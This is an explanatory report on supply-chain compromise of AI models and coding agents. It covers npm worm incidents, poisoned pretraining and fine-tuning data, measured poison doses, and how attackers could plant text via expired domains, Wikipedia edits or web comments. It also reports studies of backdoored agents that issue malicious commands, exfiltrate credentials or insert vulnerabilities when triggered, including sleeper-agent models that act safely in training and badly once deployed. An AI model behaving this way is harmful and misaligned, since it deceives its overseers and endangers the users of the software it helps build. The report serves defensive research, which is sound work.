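# Compromised models in AI software supply chains: poisoned training data, drift and unverified agents

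## What a model is in a software supply chain, and how it can be compromised

A software supply chain is everything used to make and deliver a piece of software, including libraries, editors, build servers, delivery services and, increasingly, AI models. A model may be part of the finished product or help build it, as when a coding assistant writes a function and installs the libraries that function needs. Model-level compromise is a harmful change in a model's behaviour that is stored in the model itself and present before it receives a task. Poisoned training data or tampering with the model's files can cause it. A model that nobody has attacked can do much the same damage if its behaviour drifts over time or if it follows hostile instructions in text it reads.

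### How one component reaches many users

Programmers usually build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote and released. SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software builds, calls a package that goes into someone else's build a dependency. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a team that picks a few packages may end up running many others it never chose. In SLSA's threat model, each dependency brings its own full set of threats.

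Package managers fetch packages by name from public catalogues called registries. The largest registry for the JavaScript language is npm, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency. A build pipeline is an automated workflow that fetches an author's source code, runs the tests, packs the result and publishes it to the registry. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how npm now gives a pipeline permission to publish. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the code-hosting service GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for a temporary credential. Until the credential expires minutes later, the workflow can ship code to everyone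 who installs the package.

OWASP's *Software Supply Chain Security*, a guide from a non-profit security foundation, counts code editors, version control, build tools and package managers as parts of the chain alongside the libraries, and warns that a flaw in any of them can endanger the whole chain. A worm named ChainDrop demonstrated this on a large scale on August 4, 2026. Attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. They added malicious files to the project and immediately created a release, which the project's genuine pipeline published. The malware stole developers' credentials and used them to infect more packages. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 430 infected packages. An advisory from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA,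 *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), counted over 1,300 package versions, and SecurityWeek reported a security firm's count of 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. The last figure is high partly because the worm republished many old versions of each package. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal total, which is larger than the number of machines that fetched a malicious version before its removal.

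### What a team takes on with a model

A model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A reviewer with enough time can read a software library's source code, but no one can read weights that way. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, notes that a model's knowledge is spread across its many weighted connections. A reviewer therefore has no suspicious line to find and delete.

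One way teams adopt a model is to use an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. The download contains a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, and several smaller files. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces, called tokens, that the model processes. A chat template turns a conversation into a single text, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The configuration file records the model's shape and settings. Some releases also include code for running the model, and many teams add an adapter, a small extra set of weights that adjusts a general model to one kind of work. OWASP's *Development-time threats* warns that a change to any file the model needs in order to run can introduce a malicious action or degrade its performance. Checking only the base weights could miss such a change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack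 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, give two examples: a malicious adapter changes behaviour while the base weights stay the same, and a doctored tokenizer changes how the system splits up dangerous strings.

The Coalition for Secure AI also counts the earlier checkpoints and datasets used to make a model as part of its supply chain, although they do not come with the download. Developers often start from somebody else's checkpoint and train it further, and the original developer gathered text from sources that may include much of the public internet. Anyone who adopts the model inherits all of this material, usually without a list of it.

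A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and the customer uses it through an interface without holding the weights. The customer therefore avoids the risk of opening a malicious model file on its own machines, but it cannot inspect the model or the systems around it that it also depends on, such as input filters, cached answers and load balancers. The New Zealand NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, adds that a provider can pass on weaknesses from its own suppliers or from resources shared among customers, and that such arrangements often leave unclear who is responsible for what.

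### How text becomes action

On its own, a model produces text. An agent is a model that works in a loop and acts through tools, and the program that runs the loop is the harness. The harness first sends the model a context containing the user's task, standing instructions, relevant files and a description of the available tools. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command or edit a file, the harness carries it out, perhaps after checking it against a list of permitted actions. It then appends the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

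Commands that a model generates run with the permissions of the account the team has given the harness. The operating system cannot distinguish them from commands that a developer typed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this delegated authority, and note that a harmful output can become a code commit or a shell command. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents at run time, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that operators often give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks do not stall.

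Agents also use the supply chain themselves. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary software's dependencies resolve to specific files before deployment, whereas agents pick up documents, tools and packages as they work. Bloom Security, the firm that found the npm flaw, estimates from telemetry at dozens of organisations that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, usually with no review of the package or its maintainer. Help Net Security reports these as the vendor's own figures, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

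Suppose a team that maintains a popular open-source package downloads an open-weight coding model from a public hub, along with an adapter that a stranger has tuned for the team's programming language. A developer scans the files for malware, tries the model on a few dozen tasks and approves it. The team runs the model as an agent, in a harness that gives it a shell, a file editor and a package manager. The agent can open pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they enter the main code. It can also publish packages, because the team lets it make routine version-number changes to the main branch itself, and each new version number starts the release workflow.

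A case from September 2026 shows how much that last permission grants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* recounts how someone using a maintainer's account published a malicious release to npm through the project's own pipeline. The release stayed the latest version for about 36 minutes. It even carried valid provenance, which is verifiable evidence of where something came from, who made it and what they did to it. Because the registry trusted the pipeline, permission to push code amounted to permission to publish. In the team's case, a model has that same permission.

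An agent is unverified if nobody checked where its model and tools came from or how they behave before deploying it. The team's agent is a borderline case because its developer checked some things, but none of those checks covered who trained the adapter or what data they used.

### Four things that people often confuse

Suppose a release of the team's package contains a hidden flaw that is traced to the agent. "The model was compromised" could then mean four different things.

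The first possibility is malicious code that ran when the model file was opened. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model as a combination of weights and code, and treats tampering with the code as ordinary malware. Some file formats can run code while a program loads them. An attacker would then have controlled the team's server before the model answered any questions, and the model's weights might be sound. Malware scanners are the first defence, but they are imperfect. New Zealand's NCSC cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without being flagged by security checks.

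A model's weights can produce harmful behaviour without any malicious code. Data poisoning places material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. This can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen condition, called the trigger, appears in the input. Microsoft compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. A coding agent with a backdoor could write good code for months and insert a flaw only when a task contained the trigger. Tampering directly with a stored checkpoint can have a similar effect. The joint guidance also describes a hybrid attack, in which attackers hide pieces of a malicious program among the weights for other code to reassemble and run. This is malware, although it is stored in the weights, because the harm comes from running the program and the model's answers can stay as good as before.

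A model can also change after it has been approved. Model drift is a change over time in how a deployed model behaves or performs, whether or not an attacker causes it. A provider may update a hosted model. The team may merge a new adapter or switch to a compressed version to save memory, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that there is not yet a reliable way to certify that a model's safety training survives such steps. The developer's results on a few dozen test tasks would then come from a different version of the system than the one in use.

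Finally, the agent may have read hostile text. In a prompt injection, the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. A stranger could place such text in a bug report or on a web page. Yang and colleagues build their threat model around this attacker, who tampers only with content the agent will read and not with the weights or servers.

| What happened | When it arises | Who can cause it | What an ordinary code scanner finds |
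|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code ran on loading | When a program opens the model file, before any task | Anyone who can upload or alter the file, or the code that comes with it | Often the malicious code itself, though new hiding methods get past |
| Harmful behaviour in the weights | During training or fine-tuning, or when someone alters a stored checkpoint | Anyone who can plant training data, supply an adapter or write to the model's storage | Nothing, since the behaviour exists only as numbers |
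| Behaviour changed after approval | At any time after the team's tests | The provider or the team, through an update; sometimes no one in particular | Nothing for a hosted model; at most a changed file for a local one |
| Hostile text at run time | While the agent works | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Ordinary prose, with no code in it to flag |

Harmful behaviour in the weights is the clearest case of model-level compromise. A doctored adapter, tokenizer or chat template also counts, because it comes with the model and changes what the model does from the first task onward. Malicious loading code is a borderline case, because it comes with the model and acts early but usually targets the machine that loads the model. Drift and prompt injection are not model-level compromise in the strict sense, because drift begins after approval and often involves no attacker, and prompt injection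 does not change the model.

These causes still belong in the same account, mainly because the team cannot tell them apart by looking at the bad release. The joint guidance says that a deviation from expected test results can indicate either poisoning or drift. The causes can also combine. Poisoned data can double as a prompt injection, according to the same guidance, and hostile text in a bug report could deliver the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. Whatever the cause, the harmful command runs with the same credentials, so limiting those credentials helps in every case. The repairs differ more. Malware that runs when the model loads requires rebuilding the server and replacing stolen credentials, a backdoor requires discarding the model, and drift may require only a return to the earlier version. After a prompt injection, replacing the model with a fresh copy would not help.

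### Two rates for a backdoor

Researchers use two rates to measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of tests with the trigger in which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the same behaviour. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a low false-trigger rate, so that the backdoor works when triggered and otherwise goes unnoticed.

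Suppose a tester knows the trigger for a backdoor in the team's model. She adds it to 200 coding tasks, and the model inserts the flaw in 180 of them, an attack success rate of 90%. She then runs 10,000 ordinary tasks without the trigger and finds the flaw in 5, a false-trigger rate of 0.05%. If a developer who doesn't know the trigger tries the same model on 500 ordinary tasks, the chance that the flaw appears at least once is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%, and he would probably mistake it for an ordinary error. With the few dozen tasks that the team actually ran, the chance is around 2%.

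The line between a trigger and an ordinary input is less clear than the definition suggests. Microsoft's researchers found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger can still activate a backdoor at high rates, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. A backdoor can therefore activate on text that merely resembles its trigger, and the false-trigger rate will depend on how much of that text the tester included. This rate is different from the false-positive rate that Microsoft reports for its detection tool, which measures how often the tool raises a false alarm.

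The chance of harm in practice also depends on how often the trigger appears in a team's real work, so neither rate is enough to estimate it. A backdoor with a 90% success rate is nearly harmless to a team whose tasks never contain anything like the trigger, unless an outsider can put the trigger in front of the agent. An outsider could do this to the team in the example by filing a bug report, since the team accepts them from anyone.

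## How poisoned training data becomes behaviour in a model

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it predicts each next token in a huge body of text, called the corpus. Much of that text comes from the public web. During post-training, they train the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and, if it will be an agent, uses tools.

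An attacker can target either stage of training, by posting text where a web crawler will copy it or by contributing examples to a dataset that others use for post-training. The planted material has to pass the developer's filters and change the model's behaviour despite a far larger amount of clean text, and the change has to survive any later training. Researchers have mostly measured these steps in separate experiments, so much of the debate about real-world risk is about how to combine the results.

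### What counts as a poisoned training set

Post-training data often consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the response the model should learn to give. Call the set of clean pairs C. The attacker chooses two functions. The trigger map τ puts the trigger into an input, and the payload map π gives the response the attacker wants for that input. The poisoned pairs P and the full training set D are then

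P = {(τ(x), π(x))}, D = C ∪ P,

and the poison rate is ρ = |P| / |D|, the poisoned share of all examples. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, uses essentially this definition, and allows the attacker's response to differ from one input to the next. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) supplies the formula for the poison rate, in the simpler case of a classifier, where π gives every poisoned input the same wrong label.

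The developer trains on D in the usual way, which means looking for weights that minimise

average error on D = (1 − ρ) × average error on C + ρ × average error on P.

Even if ρ is 1%, the second term can shape how the model responds to the trigger, because clean examples almost never contain the trigger and so have little effect on that response. Training can reduce both terms at once by making the model behave normally on ordinary inputs and as the attacker intends on triggered ones.

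In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker adds a short phrase to the question (τ) and replaces the correct answer in the target response with the user's guess (π). When the backdoor works, the model agrees with nearly every wrong suggestion if the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before.

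Outsiders can get such pairs into a training set in more than one way. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes a third party who contributes a few examples to a shared dataset and never touches the model. Its experiments use a poison rate of 3%, or 300 of 10,000 examples. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) considers a user who unknowingly downloads an entire poisoned dataset and trains on it.

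To poison pretraining text, which does not come in pairs, an attacker writes documents that link the trigger to the payload. The model learns the link while predicting the documents' tokens. The poison rate can mean the share of documents or of tokens, and the two can differ widely when poisoned documents are shorter or longer than average.

### Getting into the training data

The first attacks on coding models predate today's agents by several years. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues poisoned code-completion tools, which suggest the next lines while a programmer types. A few crafted files in the training data led the tools to suggest insecure encryption settings, and the researchers could target the files of a chosen project or developer. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2024), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues used poisoned files that never contained all of the insecure code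 the model learned to suggest, so scanning the training data for known bad code could miss them. With these tools, a programmer still had to accept each suggestion, but that step disappears when an agent runs its own code.

Poisoning research of this period generally assumed that the attacker's files would reach the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an attacker could get files into a training set.

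The first concerns large image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users receive from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. The researchers bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in a dataset of about 400 million. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

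The second way to poison training data matters more for language models. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, and developers train on them. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do keeps the bad edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from edit histories, without editing anything, that a well-timed attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of English articles. They add that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

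They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the domain attack on two of the image datasets, and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Users can now discard any image whose hash has changed. This also discards many harmless images, because website owners often resize and recompress pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their originals.

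A hash also cannot protect against text that was already malicious when the crawler first copied it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such text would get from a web page into a training corpus. They assumed an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites and has no influence over the crawler or the developer. They ran the test on stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and posted nothing on live sites. They replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the open-source filters behind Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

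Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section that they could detect. The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of those cases. Rule-based filters then kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, an English-language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

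or 0.13% of attempted pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting.

The paper also points out that 0.13% of the crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker would have to try to post on every page in the crawl to poison that much of it. It is more worrying that poisoned pages passed the filters at much the same rate as pages with the original comments (7.2%). The filters removed most pages because the text was poor or not in English, and they had no particular ability to recognise poison. Planted advertisements almost never reached the corpus, because the stored version of a page does not contain the advertisement's text.

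The estimate of how many pages accept comments may be too high, because server-side spam protection would not show up in a stored page. The figures also come from one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl different sites and filter them differently. Some also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims in ordinary prose remained. Developers could also strip comments from pages or filter them separately from the main text.

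### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that several kinds of poison could persist through later training when they made up 0.1% of the corpus. Larger models train on more text, so an attack that needs a fixed percentage would need more poisoned documents as models grow, and should become less practical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

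The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained every combination three times, producing 72 models.

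The hidden behaviour was harmless. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this through perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and counted an increase above 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

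This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour when they resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even as the poison rate varied between 0.1% and 5%. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests after a trigger.

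The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose gibberish, about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, because they could measure it without post-training. The experiment therefore does not show whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text alone, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few runs to explain the differences.

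### From poisoned corpus to working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined post-training directly, using a behaviour that would do serious harm. Their attacker can add text to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, but has no other access and doesn't know the model's design, its chat template or the post-training data. The attacker wants the finished agent to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The command stays the same, but the attacker can change the program at any time.

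The researchers trained three models from scratch using the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of text, which came from a public collection of web pages and included the poison. Each model then went through three rounds of clean post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples of instructions and terminal commands and another 15,000 safety examples. The second was preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with results that a program could check. The researchers repeated this with three random seeds for each poisoned configuration.

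The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a family of ordinary file paths that would occur naturally on a targeted company's machines, so that the victim's own request would supply the trigger. For each of about 1,000 test requests, the researchers sampled 32 responses and counted the attack as successful if any of them contained the malicious command. They also report the share of individual responses containing the command, which is much lower.

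| Model size | Ordinary path, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary path, single attempt | Planted rare string, any of 32 attempts | Planted rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages after all post-training, with poison at 0.1% of the corpus, and individual runs differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary path, the single-attempt rate was 1.5% in one run and 25.7% in another.

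Hu and colleagues justify the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a population of agents, but the single-attempt rate is the relevant one for one agent handling one request. The two rates also imply that the successes clustered on a minority of requests, while most requests never set off the backdoor. If every request had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%, of requests, but the measured figure was 10.5%.

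Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, may come from the kind of request used to test each one. The ordinary paths were tested in requests to set up or configure a machine, where downloading and running a script is fairly natural. The rare string was tested in everyday file and system tasks, from which the researchers had removed anything about downloading or installing. On ordinary terminal tasks without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses, and clean models never issued it on any test. But the published controls for poisoned models did not include the same setup requests with a neutral path in place of the triggering one, so they leave open how much the kind of request contributed.

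The poison's effect depended heavily on how it was written. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% figure, while documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the command reached only 3.2%. The researchers suspect that clean post-training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. Poison written as prose is also harder to filter out of a corpus, because it has no distinctive format to search for. It may also survive automatic rewriting best, given what happened to the false claims in Graf and colleagues' test.

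The backdoor survived post-training, and its measured effect grew. With the ordinary path, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% on the 32-attempt measure straight after pretraining, when it had not yet learned the chat format, and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Later rounds barely changed the score. Testing only the base model could therefore have greatly understated the problem.

The backdoor also did not visibly reduce the models' capability. On general benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poisoned training data and 58.3% without it. On terminal tasks, the poisoned models chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

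The last two numbers reflect how limited these agents were. They answered in a single turn, and the researchers searched the text of each answer for the command without running it. A second model judged that 98.5% of the commands in the ordinary-path tests would have worked as written. It is unknown whether this kind of backdoor would be more or less reliable in a production agent, which works over many turns.

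### Rates, counts and the size of the corpus

At a poison rate of 0.1%, a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, with one run at each rate. At 0.01%, or 10 million tokens, the backdoor appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 0.8% of requests. At 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, it did so on 1.4% of requests, and a single attempt succeeded 0.07% of the time. The researchers attribute the higher figure at the lower poison rate to noise. The trigger-free versions of the same tasks produced no successes, so the effect at the lowest rate is probably real, though small.

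This result doesn't test Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters and the percentage doesn't. When the corpus stays the same size, cutting the poison rate by a factor of ten also cuts the number of poisoned tokens by a factor of ten, so either could explain a change in the result. Separating the two requires putting a fixed number of poisoned documents in corpora of different sizes, as Souly and colleagues did.

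Hu and colleagues' appendix includes a few runs with differently sized corpora, 15 billion tokens for the smallest model and 40 billion for the middle one. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never appeared at any of the three sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final 32-attempt rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The rates neither stayed constant nor changed steadily with model size. These were single runs, so they are weak evidence.

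The failure with 250 documents contradicts Souly and colleagues' result less directly than it seems. Hu and colleagues' documents were around 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 held 420,000. Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document run is the closer match in tokens, and it barely worked. The two studies also tested different behaviours, and it is easier for a model to produce gibberish than to issue a precise command in the right circumstances after three rounds of further training. The 250-document figure is therefore well supported for one simple behaviour in models that had no post-training, but nobody should quote it as the number needed to backdoor an agent.

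Whether success depends on the percentage of poisoned tokens or their count makes a large practical difference. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion training tokens. If the percentage matters, a rate of 0.1% in such a corpus means 11 billion poisoned tokens, or 55 million documents of 200 tokens. At Graf and colleagues' survival rate, an attacker would have to attempt more than 40 billion pages, which is impractical. If the count matters, the same 100 million tokens that worked in the smaller corpus might be enough, but that still means about 500,000 documents and close to 400 million attempted pages. Both estimates are rough because they assume that Hu and colleagues' documents would pass the filters as often as short comments do. They suggest that the dose behind the 92.7% result would be very hard to deliver through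 comment sections, even if only the count matters. An attacker with a better route than comments, or a more efficient way of writing the poison, would need to attempt fewer pages.

### Data that other models wrote

Developers also train models on text that other models produced. They can filter this text for harmful content, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no visible connection to that trait.

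In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke the required format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. In another version, the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers after being trained on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of harmless questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

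The transfer depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model, or from models with nearly the same weights, which limits the danger considerably. With different base models, the effect mostly vanished. The researchers explained this mathematically for a simplified case. If two models share their starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. The information apparently lies in statistical patterns specific to one set of weights, so a person or program that reads the data for its meaning will not find it.

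Subliminal learning does not fit the definition of a poisoned training set very well, since it involves no trigger and the data contain no recognisable payload. The traits in these experiments were always present, so the results do not establish that a hidden backdoor would pass from teacher to student in the same way. It helps a team choosing training data to know which model generated it, because the effect mostly depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model on output from an unrelated model therefore faces little of this risk. If the data came from a stranger's modified copy of the same open-weight model, traits could transfer, and filtering the text would not be much protection.

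### From small models to frontier developers

The poisoning experiments all used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with every increase in size, and they expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. Their evidence for this is weak because they tested only three sizes and the results varied widely between runs.

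Graf and colleagues, however, found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect during clean fine-tuning. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the bias before fine-tuning was about 19 percentage points at all sizes. Fine-tuning reduced it to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

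The two results may not conflict. Graf and colleagues' bias had no trigger and could appear whenever the companies came up, so ordinary conversation in the fine-tuning data might well have weakened it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor needed a condition that never occurred in clean post-training. If that is the explanation, triggered behaviour would be more durable in larger models and general biases less durable, but nobody has tested both kinds of poison in the same models.

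Frontier developers do filter their data, but Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both put their poison straight into the training set, past the point where a filter would have worked. Their success rates therefore apply only to poison that has already reached the training set. Graf and colleagues provide an estimate for that earlier step, but it comes from a single open pipeline. A developer with stricter filters could do much better, though it is hard to tell from outside how much. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now insert an extra phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is unknown. Souly and colleagues' results with continued clean training give some reason to hope that it would help.

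The type of payload also matters. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, which a monitor might recognise. They did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent write subtle flaws suited to each codebase, which the earlier work on code completion suggests is worth trying. This behaviour would presumably be harder to plant, and it would be much harder to notice.

On balance, the evidence shows that clean post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor and that ordinary web filters are not designed to catch one. It doesn't show that an outsider could compromise a current frontier model by posting on the web. The poison would have to survive undisclosed filters and a far longer training process, and no one has measured the dose needed at that scale.

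The small models in these experiments are much closer to what many software teams use. The team in the earlier example, with its open-weight coding model and an adapter from a stranger, is working at about the same scale as Souly and colleagues when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model. A fine-tuning dataset may have only a few thousand examples and no filtering beyond a quick look, so a contributor is far more likely to get poisoned examples into training than someone who posts comments and waits for a crawler to collect them. Whoever trains and publishes the adapter chooses every example used to train it.

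## Backdoors that act through a coding agent's tools

The stranger who trained the team's adapter also chose the training method, and could test and retrain the adapter before publishing it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of backdoors in AI agents, lists published checkpoints as a place to plant one, along with shared datasets and crowdsourced fine-tuning. Once someone downloads the model, though, the attacker can no longer adjust it and usually doesn't know who is running it or in which harness.

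A backdoor also becomes more dangerous when its output is a tool call, because the harness runs the call directly if its format is valid and the team's permissions allow it. The attacker doesn't have to persuade a person to act on the output, as they would with a chatbot.

### Sleeper Agents and the effect of further training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. A backdoored model wrote secure code when a simple cue in the prompt indicated that it was still in training, and inserted vulnerabilities when the cue indicated that it had been deployed. Anthropic, the AI company behind the work, published sample answers in a follow-up post. The secure and insecure versions look much alike, and a reader has to know how attackers insert commands into database queries to see the difference.

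The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them. None reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models behaved much like clean ones without the trigger. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder for a tester to find, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it.

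The study did not show that models become deceptive on their own or estimate how many published models contain backdoors. Its artificial backdoors may also differ from other backdoors in important ways. In Anthropic's follow-up, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not. The researchers warned that this result might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor.

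The training in *Sleeper Agents* was meant to make a model safe, but a team that downloads a model is more likely to train it for its own kind of work. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a backdoor. They gave three open-weight coding models a backdoor that made an agent send stored credentials to an attacker. Then they trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first by fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successful software tasks and then by reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks.

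Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in a task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is a difference of six cases in 100, and the researchers do not know whether it would happen again.

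A developer's own fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor considerably, a more hopeful result than the one in *Sleeper Agents*. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how much of the backdoor is left. An attacker can also build the backdoor to withstand later training. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the 7-billion-parameter model still had an attack success rate of 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

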